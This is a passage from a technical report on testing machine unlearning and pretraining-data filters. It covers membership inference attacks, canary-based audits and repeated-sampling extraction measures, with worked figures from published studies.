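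Hayes and colleagues also tested unlearning on a language model, Google's PaLM 2. They could not retrain it from scratch, so they tested only what it had learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples, with or without 300 invented ones: 100 random strings, 100 private details such as a named person's salary, and 100 false or hostile answers. After checking that the models had memorised the invented examples, they unlearned one group at a time. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at around 80% or higher for the private details and false answers, however long the unlearning continued. Each curve used only ten reference models, so the exact figures are rough, but they are well above 50%.

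### Forgetting too much

The random strings behaved differently. After two passes of unlearning, the scores of the forgotten strings largely overlapped with those of never-seen strings, and U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply. With further passes, the model came to find the forgotten strings much less likely than strings it had never seen. By the tenth pass the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning. Hayes and colleagues call this over-unlearning. (Some later work, including a 2025 paper discussed below, uses the word for damage to the retain set instead.)

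Hayes and colleagues tried to fix this by dropping each string from the unlearning process once its score had fallen to the average for never-seen strings. Many of the scores kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to treat any random string as unlikely, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

*Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) measured attack accuracy after every pass for three unlearning methods on four datasets. The results depended heavily on the learning rate and the stopping point. A test on one checkpoint is therefore poor evidence about another, even one only a few passes away.

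Over-unlearning can also inflate a common score for the test, the share of forgotten examples that a simple attack based on the model's confidence labels as never seen. A model with abnormally low confidence on every forgotten example would score a perfect 1, yet U-LiRA would easily pick those examples out. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports a score of 0.99 for its method and concludes that it "effectively removes the information about the forget set". The right target is the score of a model retrained without the forgotten examples, which may well be lower than 0.99.

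### Harm to the retain set

Unlearning can weaken the privacy of people who did not ask for deletion. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, membership inference worked better on more than half of the retained examples after unlearning with either SCRUB or SPARSITY. The share was nearly 70% for NegGrad+, which trains in reverse on the forget set and normally on the retain set. Many methods train further on the retain set to preserve the model's accuracy, which probably makes the model memorise that data more deeply. Tsiolakis and colleagues saw a similar effect with another method, SFTC.

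Unlearning can also reduce a model's accuracy on data it should have kept. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, measured accuracy on retained CIFAR-10 photographs of the kind that models memorise most strongly. A retrained model classified 96% of them correctly, while models unlearned with four inexact methods averaged 65%. Those models were still more than 94% accurate on the retain set as a whole, so neither the usual check of retain-set accuracy nor an attack on the forget set would have detected the damage.

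After unlearning, every example is forgotten, retained or unseen, and some attacks are designed to distinguish all three. Hayes and colleagues ran a three-way version of U-LiRA and found no loss of accuracy. Retained examples were easy to recognise, and most mistakes confused forgotten examples with unseen ones.

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, gave the attacker access to the model both before and after unlearning. Their attack uses both versions' confidence in the correct label to classify each example as forgotten, retained or unseen. Confidence tends to start high and drop for forgotten examples, stays high for retained ones, and tends to be lower throughout for unseen ones. On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, the attack classified 92.5% of examples correctly, compared with a third for random guessing.

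That figure is for full retraining, which removes the data by definition. The attack succeeded because the earlier model had been trained on the data, so its success does not indicate incomplete removal. The attack scored only 82.9% against gradient ascent, a crude method that trains in reverse on the forget set. Treating a lower score as better unlearning would therefore rank gradient ascent above retraining. The attack measures the risk of letting people query the model both before and after unlearning.

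Unlearning also exposes the retain set, the data that was not deleted. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, explain that removing other data barely changes a model's confidence about retained examples, because the model has memorised them, but changes its confidence about unseen examples more. A user who asks for deletion may have a good reason to query the model before and after unlearning, to check that the deletion happened, and could compare the outputs to learn about other people's data.

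Fu and colleagues also report that an older attack labelled more retained examples as members after unlearning than before, for all five unlearning methods they tried. With SCRUB on CIFAR-10, the share rose from 80.6% to 87.7%. The share would also rise if the attack had started labelling more examples as members in general, including unseen ones, so this is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Choosing examples and comparisons

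Hayes and colleagues picked their forget sets at random within a class. Naderloui and colleagues argue that random selection understates the leak, because models memorise most examples only weakly. They ran LiRA on ordinary models to find the examples that were easiest to identify, and mixed these with well-protected ones in the forget set, so that the strongly memorised examples acted rather like canaries.

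They also reported the share of forgotten examples an attack catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of never-seen ones, which is a stricter measure than accuracy. Guessing would catch 1%. This measure shows when an attack can identify a few people's data with near certainty, even if its accuracy is close to 50%. The table gives their results for SCRUB on CIFAR-10, where RULI is their own attack.

| Forgotten examples under attack | U-LiRA catches | RULI catches |
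|---|---|---|
| Random, from one class | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Strongly memorised, mixed with well-protected ones | 8.6% | 11.8% |

The choice of examples affected the results far more than the choice of attack did. Passing the test on random examples is therefore weak evidence that a model has unlearned someone's unusual data.

Naderloui and colleagues' second objection is that U-LiRA takes its never-seen curve from retrained models, while the model under test has been through unlearning, which may have changed how it responds even to examples it never saw. RULI adds a third group of reference models, which never saw the example but unlearned other data, so the tester can measure two things separately. Comparing forgotten examples with never-seen ones, both on unlearned models, measures privacy, or whether an outsider can tell what the developer deleted. What the paper calls efficacy is whether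 the model responds to the example as a retrained model would, and it is measured by comparing unlearned models with retrained ones.

The privacy and efficacy questions can have very different answers. For the sparsity-based method on CIFAR-10, RULI's accuracy was 54.4% on the privacy question and 81.1% on the efficacy question. It was fairly hard to identify which examples had been unlearned, but easy to distinguish the resulting model from a retrained one. A developer who claims that some data no longer influences a model needs the efficacy result, because the privacy result alone would have been misleading in this case.

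Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, go further and argue that a failed membership attack does not imply forgetting. Many attacks are trained to separate training examples from unseen ones and then used to classify forgotten examples, which may resemble neither. I think this is a serious problem for the population attacks that work this way, but much less serious for U-LiRA, which fits a curve to forgotten examples directly.

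Their alternative treats the model's internal representations of the forgotten examples as a blend of two groups:

F_forgotten ≈ (1 − ρ) F_member + ρ F_unseen

The estimate of ρ measures the degree of forgetting from 0 to 1, and the method needs no reference models. However, an over-unlearned example may lie outside any blend of the two groups, so ρ could describe it badly. The method is therefore more suitable as a low-compute first check than as a replacement for comparison with retrained models.

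### The cost of reference models

Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining, but U-LiRA requires retraining many times. A developer able to train 128 retrained baselines could simply release one of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* and propose a measure that can work with a single reference model. They also think a yes-or-no membership test is poorly suited to inexact unlearning, because these methods leave examples partly forgotten. Their measure instead places each example on a scale between the original model's response and that of a model that can only generalise from other data.

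The number of reference models varies widely between papers. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026), which calls U-LiRA the strongest per-example benchmark to date, used 128 reference models and 128 targets. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) used only three unlearned and three retrained reference models. Its attack was still right at least 67% of the time against every method in the paper, which is good evidence that traces of the forgotten data remained. A score of 50% would have been very weak evidence of successful unlearning, because three points are hardly enough to fit a curve.

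For a large language model, training even three retrained baselines is usually infeasible. Testers can instead use small models or, like Hayes and colleagues, data that the model saw only in fine-tuning. Extending either kind of result to the pretraining data of a large model requires further argument. The next section covers the problems with membership inference on pretrained language models when no retrained reference models are available.

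### LiRA on well-trained models

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, question how strong LiRA is. Earlier tests attacked models that were far too confident about their training data. In the original set-up for CIFAR-10, the average loss, the measure of error used in training, was 71 times as high on test photographs as on training ones. Ordinary precautions against overfitting, such as randomly altering the photographs during training, cut the ratio to about 2 and slightly improved test accuracy.

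The precautions also made LiRA much weaker. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified 10.3% of training examples without them and 2.7% with them. When the developer also started from a model pretrained on other images, it identified 0.5%.

Membership inference is also harder for a real attacker because they have to set the threshold using reference models alone, without seeing which examples the target model was trained on, and because training examples are usually a small minority of the candidates. If one candidate in 100 is a member, on average 95% of the candidates LiRA flags as members are correctly identified for the overconfident models, compared with 67% with the precautions and 49% with pretraining as well. These percentages vary widely between models.

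LiRA's results for individual examples were also unstable. When Jebreel and colleagues ran the whole experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed, the attack flagged 4,833 examples in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. Its ranking of examples from most to least vulnerable was more stable. Anyone using LiRA to choose a difficult forget set, as Naderloui and colleagues did, would therefore be safer ranking examples across several runs than taking the ones flagged in a single run.

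These experiments did not involve unlearning, but they have implications for it. Hayes and colleagues trained their models without random alterations and reached only 73% test accuracy, so a well-trained model would probably leak less. Less leakage is better for privacy, but it makes membership inference a weaker test of unlearning. If a model barely reveals its training data even before unlearning, an attack will fail afterward whether or not the unlearning did anything.

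In the best-protected CIFAR-10 models, the strongest version of LiRA would rank a random training example above a random unseen one only 57% of the time. A developer of such a model could skip unlearning and still come close to passing the test. The tester should therefore report how well the attack worked before unlearning, as Hayes and colleagues did. A more demanding positive control would be a model that the tester has deliberately unlearned badly, for instance by stopping after a single pass.

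### What a pass certifies

A good result on U-LiRA supports only the claim that, for the examples tested, this attack could not distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the test. Suppose a tester runs the attack on 200 forgotten and 200 never-seen examples, and it guesses correctly half the time. If the guesses are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 55%, so the result cannot rule out an advantage of a few points. Guesses about the same model may well not be independent, which would make the uncertainty greater.

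A different attack might also have succeeded. U-LiRA uses only the model's confidence in the correct label and assumes that these scores are normally distributed. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned models' scores had two peaks but the same mean and spread as the retrained models' scores. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while a version that made no assumption about the distribution's shape was right nearly 80% of the time. On one real photograph, dropping the assumption raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. They add that a developer could easily give any model two-peaked scores without retraining it, so a tester who expects the developer to game the test should try more than one kind of distribution.

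Within these limits, the test suits claims about particular records. If a hospital deletes one patient's scan, the rest of the training data is unlikely to reveal that the scan was there, and the patient's concern is whether someone can find out that it was.

Passing this test does not show that a model has lost dangerous knowledge, because many documents can teach the same knowledge. If a developer unlearns the virology papers but leaves the textbooks in, a model that perfectly matches the retrained baseline passes the test but may still answer virology questions well. SCRUB has an optional step that goes back to the checkpoint where errors on the forget set are closest to errors on similar unseen data, because a retrained model may still do well on the forgotten examples. A model that had lost all its virology knowledge would probably fail the test, because it would no longer match the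 baseline.

The developer could widen the forget set to include every document that teaches the subject. The baseline would then be a model trained on data with those documents filtered out, and a pass would be better evidence about what the model knows. But the test would still only compare the model's confidence on those documents with the baseline's. It would not show whether an attacker could recover the virology knowledge by training the model further.

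## Membership inference as a test of what was in the pretraining data

An author may want to show that their book was in a language model's pretraining data, the huge body of text from which the model first learns. A developer who has filtered out virology papers wants to show that those papers were not in the data. Both could use membership inference, but the author needs a low false positive rate, so that an accusation is unlikely to be wrong, while the developer needs a high true positive rate, so that the attack would probably have detected any papers the filter missed.

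Reference models would give both rates, but hardly anyone can afford to train them for a large language model.

### Why an outsider cannot bound the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an outsider cannot use such an attack to prove that a model learned from a document, however good the attack is. Suppose a developer collects a training set that includes document *x*, then flips a coin to decide whether to drop it. Let D₀ be the set without *x*. The tester computes a statistic T(f, x), such as model *f*'s average error in predicting the document's words, and accuses the developer if the result falls in a chosen region S. The false positive rate is:

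FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f ~ Train(D₀)

The probability is taken over all the models that training on D₀ might have produced. The outsider has only one model, does not know what is in D₀, and could not afford to train on it anyway.

Many testers instead measure how often the attack flags other documents that the model cannot have seen. This tests one model on many documents rather than many models on one document, which can produce a very different false positive rate. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, half of the models trained without *x* happen to predict it very well, but none of them predicts any other unseen document well. An attack that flags well-predicted documents has a false positive rate of 50% on *x*, but the tester would measure 0%.

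The unseen documents also have to resemble the suspect one. Documents written after the model's training cutoff often don't, because they cover newer events and different topics. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, measured the effect of a mismatch using OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They used AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. When they deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

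Some researchers reduce the mismatch by comparing documents from just before and just after the cutoff. One group did this with arXiv preprints for the model OpenLLaMA, and simple classifiers could not tell the two sets apart. But a February cutoff means only that the newest data dates from February. If the developer had downloaded its preprints a year earlier, the training data would contain none of the preprints from just before the cutoff, and the test would miss all the older ones it did contain.

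Another proposal, to compare a published text with drafts that the author never released, is flawed because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A developer then removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data still includes reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia pages about Harry Potter. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to rewrite all of those pages and retrain the model.

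An unseen example that resembles a training example can cause a false positive, even when nobody has written about the training example. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks on image classifiers often flagged unseen pictures as training data when they resembled a training picture. The false positive rate on these pictures was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the attacks can identify a kind of picture that the model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which picture it was trained on.

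### What a developer can do that an outsider cannot

Zhang and colleagues accept that membership inference is sound when the tester controls the training data and can train models with and without the document. But a developer who controls the data can search it directly instead. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) searched OLMo 2's training data for passages of 40 or more words that matched documents they planned to use as unseen examples. They had to replace 156 of the documents.

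Searching for exact wording misses paraphrases. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" because an unseen text may overlap heavily with the training data, and a reworded text may keep the sensitive content without matching the original. A developer worried about dangerous knowledge needs to find the reworded text too.

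Outsiders also have to trust the developer's records. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, 2023) showed that the owner of a small image classifier can forge a training log that omits a chosen example but leads to almost the same model. This worked for at least 87.8% of training examples on one dataset and 98.8% on another. They add that their result does not affect a developer's own tests before release.

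Membership inference might help when documents have been paraphrased or when others don't trust the developer. But a developer who cites a failed attack needs a positive control, a model trained with the documents, to show that the attack can detect them. For virology papers, that means building the model that the filter was meant to prevent. Zhang and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which not knowing the training data prevents someone from building a model without the documents. The developer knows the data but is stopped by the cost and danger of training the model.

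Repeating only the last part of training takes much less compute. Banaei and colleagues reran the final 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training for OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, after its initial training on 4 trillion. They had paired documents by source, length and difficulty, and they inserted one document chosen at random from each of the 7,814 pairs. The Allen Institute for AI had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so the researchers could compare the two models directly.

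For documents inserted once, the comparison had an AUC of 0.767. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack detected only 3.8% of them. A failed attack therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.97 (0.962/0.99) and lowers the odds that the document was in the pretraining data by only 3%. A better statistic raised the detection rate to 8.8%, and separate thresholds for each type of document raised it to 31.4%, mostly by detecting short question-and-answer posts.

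Combining many documents works far better. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues detected training on the inserted set 80% of the time, at a 5% false positive rate. If the test detects nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, which cuts the odds that the model was trained on the set almost fivefold. The test does not require an exact copy of the original run. It took 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, but 87 with the public checkpoint from before the final stage.

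This could be useful for checking a filter, since a developer cares about virology papers as a group. The developer could withhold a random half of the papers from training, send the rest through the filter, and compare the model's scores on the two halves. But those 13 pairs are enough only if every paper in the second half reaches the model. If the filter lets through a tenth of them, the average difference is ten times smaller, and the test needs roughly a hundred times as many pairs.

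The random split is essential. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the model also got better at predicting arXiv preprints it had never seen, probably because it had trained on many others. That improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from seeing a particular preprint. When they compared 13 unseen preprints with unseen question-and-answer posts, the test wrongly identified the preprints as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

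### How often a strong attack succeeds

The catch rate could be low because the attacks that are practical to run are weak. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They attacked models of several sizes with LiRA, using 128 reference models each time. In the main experiment, they trained each model on every document once and used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power.

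| Parameters in the model | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The AUC never reached 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%. Many membership predictions for individual documents could also change with the order of the training data.

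Hayes and colleagues got higher scores when they departed from ordinary training by repeating data. Training a 44-million-parameter model on half the data twice, instead of all of it once, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. A 140-million-parameter model trained for ten passes through its data reached 0.797.

Repetition has a similar effect in larger models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model, choosing at random how many times each would appear. Four simple attacks had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58 on texts that appeared once, but at least 0.98 on texts that appeared 64 times. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised a text less than one trained on 100 billion. A paper that appears once among trillions of tokens may therefore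 be even harder to detect, although larger models memorise more.

Attacks that need no reference models do worse on pretraining data. The best of the 18 attacks that Shi and colleagues tried on OLMo 2 averaged an AUC of 0.68 across all stages of training. One of the top two, which compares the model's error on a text with how far ordinary software can compress it, averaged 0.78 on the middle stage but only 0.59 on pretraining. The 0.78 came largely from curated mathematics problems, which were unusually easy to detect. Even 0.59 may be too high, because Shi and colleagues matched their documents for quality, date and vocabulary but not for how hard they were to predict. When Banaei and colleagues matched for difficulty as well, no attack of this kind exceeded 0.57 overall.

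Results from fine-tuned models can make membership inference look more effective on pretraining data than it is. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports identifying 66.3% of the training examples at a 1% false positive rate, but it attacked GPT-2, a small model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. A developer who used that figure as the true positive rate for pretraining data would greatly overstate how strongly a failed attack suggests that a text was not in the data.

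On present evidence, a membership inference attack that fails to detect individual documents only weakly supports a claim that a filter removed them. Even if a model had trained once on every virology paper, the attack would miss most of them.

### Most accusations can be wrong even when false positives are rare

Suppose a developer uses membership inference to look for papers that slipped past the filter. The attack correctly flags 10% of the papers that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those that were not. The developer tests 10,000 papers, of which 100 slipped through.

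| | In the training data | Not in the training data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 99 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 9,801 | 9,891 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 10 of the 109 flagged papers, or about 9%, were in the training data. In general, if π is the share of candidates that are members, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of correct accusations is:

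πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

If the attack doesn't flag a paper, the chance that the paper was in the pretraining data falls only from 1% to 0.91%, so the developer has learned almost nothing about it.

A better filter leaves fewer members among the candidates, so a larger share of the candidates flagged as members are false positives. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 79% of flagged candidates would be members if half of all candidates were, but only 17% if one in 20 were, and 0.8% if one in 500 were.

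Published success rates often come from tests in which half the candidates are members. In a test by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 documents that LiRA scored highest for one model were members. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, about 2.4% of the documents above the same cutoff would have been members.

### Random canaries

An outsider can get a valid false positive rate by planting the evidence in advance. Zhang and colleagues' recommended method uses a canary, a random string hidden in a document before anyone collects it. The author draws the string *x* uniformly from a large set X, perhaps all nine-digit numbers, and publishes it with the document. After the developer has trained the model, the tester ranks every string in X by how well the model predicts it, and makes an accusation if *x* is among the top *k*. The false positive rate then has a simple limit:

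FPR = Pr[rank(f, x, X) ≤ k] ≤ k/|X|

To prove this, take any model *f* that did not depend on which string the author drew. At most *k* strings can rank in its top *k*. Since *x* was equally likely to be any of the |X| strings, its chance of ranking in the top *k* is at most k/|X|. This bound holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over the models that training might have produced.

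The tester doesn't need to retrain the model, because the random draw of the string replaces the randomness of training. The tester also doesn't need to rank all billion nine-digit numbers. Comparing the canary with 999 unused strings drawn the same way, and accepting only a top-ten place, limits the false positive rate to 1%.

The proof fails if the string influences other training documents, as "Harry Potter" did. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the string in a web page's code so that nobody reads or quotes it.

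The limit applies only to false positives. The test can still miss a canary that was in the training data, because the model may not have memorized it. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) found that short and medium-length sequences did not help detection even when repeated 100 times. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) studied hashes, the random-looking codes that software uses to identify files, in the training data of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. One long hash was clearly detectable after 12 occurrences, but detection was robust only beyond about 90.

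Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, describe a way to test a model that is already trained. They look for hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency addresses in the suspect documents, generate new strings by the same rules, and check whether the model treats the originals differently. In tests on two families of open models, the method correctly identified training data with no false positives. It might suit checking a filter for hacking material, since reports on malicious software often list file hashes, but virology papers probably contain fewer suitable strings. If a hash also appears on other pages, a positive result shows only that the hash was somewhere in the training data.

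*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) also works with a single trained model. It replaces LiRA's reference models with the target model's responses to unseen examples that resemble the one under test. If these examples are too similar to the original, the model's memory of the original affects those responses too. A developer can reduce that problem by scoring the similar examples on a version of the model saved early in training. The method closed much of the gap with attacks that use reference models, but only on image classifiers, so it can't yet support a claim about a language model's pretraining data.

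### A filter check with canaries

These results suggest how a developer could test a filter without training a model on dangerous papers. The design below was made for this report and is not a published protocol, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. Before filtering, an auditor draws ten random strings and adds each one to 640 different virology papers that the filter should remove.
2. As a positive control, the auditor draws 30 more strings and adds them to harmless papers that the filter should keep. Ten of the strings go into 4 papers each, ten into 16 and ten into 64.
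3. The developer filters the data and trains the model as usual.
4. The auditor ranks each string against 999 unused ones and counts it as detected if it comes in the top ten.

Suppose the auditor detects all ten control strings that were in 64 papers, none of those in 4 or 16 papers, and none of the virology strings. If the filter had let through a tenth of the virology papers, each virology string would have reached the model about 64 times. Detecting all ten controls at that level puts the test's true positive rate there at 74% or more, with 95% confidence.

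If a tenth of the papers had got through, the test would therefore have missed any one virology string at most 26% of the time. It would have missed all ten far less often if the results were independent, but they may not be, because they all come from the same model. Even if the ten strings count as only one trial, the null result reduces the odds of such a leak by a factor of almost four. It is much weaker evidence against a leak of 2.5%, which would leave about 16 copies of each string, because the test detected none of the controls at that level.

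The controls are informative only if the developer treats both groups of strings alike. The developer should run the filter on each paper without its string, so that the string doesn't affect the result. Software that deletes repeated text might remove the strings, which would make the controls fail and the check void. Wei and colleagues found that a model did not retain texts that appeared only in the first quarter of its training, so the harmless papers should appear throughout training, as the virology papers would have.

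Adding more canaries does not always improve a test. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) found that canaries in the same model can interfere with one another, and that tests on a single training run remain weaker than tests on many. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) notes that canaries resembling the real data may offer more reassurance about that data. Random strings give an exact false positive rate, but a model may memorize them more or less easily than a paragraph of virology.

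*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a close precedent for planting known material to calibrate a test. It proposes adding some test questions to the training data at known rates, then using them to estimate how much memorisation has inflated a model's score.

Searching the filtered data for the virology strings is easier, and a developer should do that first. The search would find even a single copy, but only in the data the developer chose to search. The canary test also checks that the developer trained the model on that data and did not add the papers back later. An outside auditor can run the test without seeing the data, as long as the developer reveals the probability the model gives each token. The auditor should keep secret which papers are marked, since a developer who knew could remove only those.

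A pass supports a claim only about papers like the marked ones. If the auditor marked only English-language journal articles, the filter may still have missed a Russian translation or a forum post that explains the same method. A pass also doesn't show what the model has learned.

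## Training-data extraction as a test of removal

To find out whether a model has memorised a passage, a tester usually gives it the first part and checks whether it continues with the second part word for word. Each part is often 50 tokens long. A developer who claims to have removed the passage wants the model not to reproduce the second part.

Extracting a passage verbatim is strong evidence that the model learned it, because a long exact match is unlikely by chance. Suppose a model that had never seen the text gave each correct token a probability of one half, a high estimate for most prose. It would produce the right 50 tokens about once in 10^15 attempts. The evidence is weaker for text that follows a template or pattern, because a model can predict each token with near certainty without having seen the text.

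### Completing text after its removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often this exception matters. They trained language models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then prompted them with the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether they produced the next 25. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these openings. After they deleted every exact copy of the completed text from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, it still completed about 40% of those openings.

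The researchers searched the training data for a random sample of the texts that the model could still complete, and found near-copies of every one. Many were templates, such as a genealogy website's sentence about family history, repeated with a different surname on each page. A stricter filter removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with the list. This cut the share that the model could complete to about 1%, but it also discarded 31% of the training data. The remaining completions were mostly predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals.

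The original model completed all of these openings, so a model trained on the exact copies is only about 2.5 times as likely (1/0.4) to complete one as a model trained without them. Under the stricter filter, the ratio is about 100. A completion therefore shows that the model learned the text, but not necessarily from the document that the developer deleted. The source doesn't matter for a claim that users cannot get the text, but a claim that the document's influence is gone requires comparison with a model retrained without the document.

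Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately exploit the gap. They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of a new text, for instance with about half the tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete the original text, although searching the fine-tuning data for that text would have found only fragments.

### Why one output is not enough

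Most extraction tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. This gives the same output every time, whereas most deployed models sample at random from the likely tokens.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the target, but the correct 37th token ranked second in probability, so the output diverged from the target and the passage counted as not extracted. Under random sampling, the model produced the whole target 16.2% of the time.

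Write *q* for the probability that one sample reproduces the target. The probability that at least one of *n* independent samples does so is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

To reach a chosen probability *p*, an attacker needs:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If a model has a probability *q* of 0.001 of producing a passage in any one sample, a tester needs about 2,300 samples for a 90% chance of extracting it at least once. A test with one sample, or even a hundred, would probably miss the passage.

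A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate *q*, the chance that one sample reproduces the passage, without drawing any samples. Multiplying the probabilities that the model gives each correct token, in order, yields *q* exactly and takes about as much computation as one ordinary test. A tester who sees only outputs has to rely on the zero-failure bound. After 1,000 samples without a match, *q* could still be as high as 0.3%. If *q* were 0.03%, a test of 1,000 samples would miss the passage about three times in four, but someone who drew 10,000 samples would extract it 95% of the time.

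Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 87%, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, but random sampling does so only about once in 1,000 attempts.

Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 emails from the models' training data. The third column of the table gives the share of these emails that a model could produce, given unlimited attempts, when sampling each token from the 40 most likely.

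| Model | Extracted by greedy decoding | Extractable with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

With unlimited samples, a model might produce text it never memorised. As a control, the researchers ran the smaller model on 10,000 emails from outside its training data. The model had at least a 90% chance of producing a given email within 500,000 samples for 4.4% of the training emails but only 0.3% of the others. The control is imperfect because its emails came from a dataset for spam filters and may have been harder to predict, but the gap is large.

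Greedy decoding can rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model, but a lower rate under repeated sampling. A developer who used greedy tests to choose between two unlearned models could pick the one that leaks more under sampling. The probabilistic test is easy to adopt. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy audits, includes it, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to diffusion language models.

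### Repeated sampling from unlearned models

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, applied repeated sampling to unlearning. They scored answers to questions about the forgotten material rather than word-for-word passages, so their test also catches some rewording. When each answer either leaks the information or does not, Leak@k is the probability that at least one of *k* answers leaks it. The researchers drew 200 answers to each question and counted the number *c* that leaked. They then calculated how often a random choice of *k* answers from the 200 would include a leak:

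1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If two of the 200 answers leak, Leak@1 is 1% and Leak@128 is 87%.

One benchmark was TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, 20 of whom the model has to forget. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with unrestricted random sampling. A separate language model judged whether each answer contained the fact the model was supposed to forget.

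| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 4.1% |

GradDiff trains in reverse on the forget set and normally on the retain set. NPO penalises a model for making the forgotten answers more likely than the original model did, and BLUR-NPO is a variant. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds any leaks to the forget set.

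Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But the second row shows that even the retrained model, which had never seen the 20 authors, "leaked" 62.2% of the answers in 128 attempts, presumably because many were guessable or the judge was lenient. Only leakage above that figure is evidence of remaining knowledge, and the excess is about 21 percentage points for GradDiff and 12 for NPO. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model, and RULE leaked so much less that anyone could tell it apart from the retrained model. RULE may be a good way to keep answers from users, but its low score does not show that the model resembles one that never had the data.

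The number of samples matters most to an attacker who can recognise the right answer. Someone trying to recover a password can test each candidate, so one correct output in 2,300 may be enough. But an attacker who samples 128 answers to a question about an invented author's favourite genre has no way to tell which is right.

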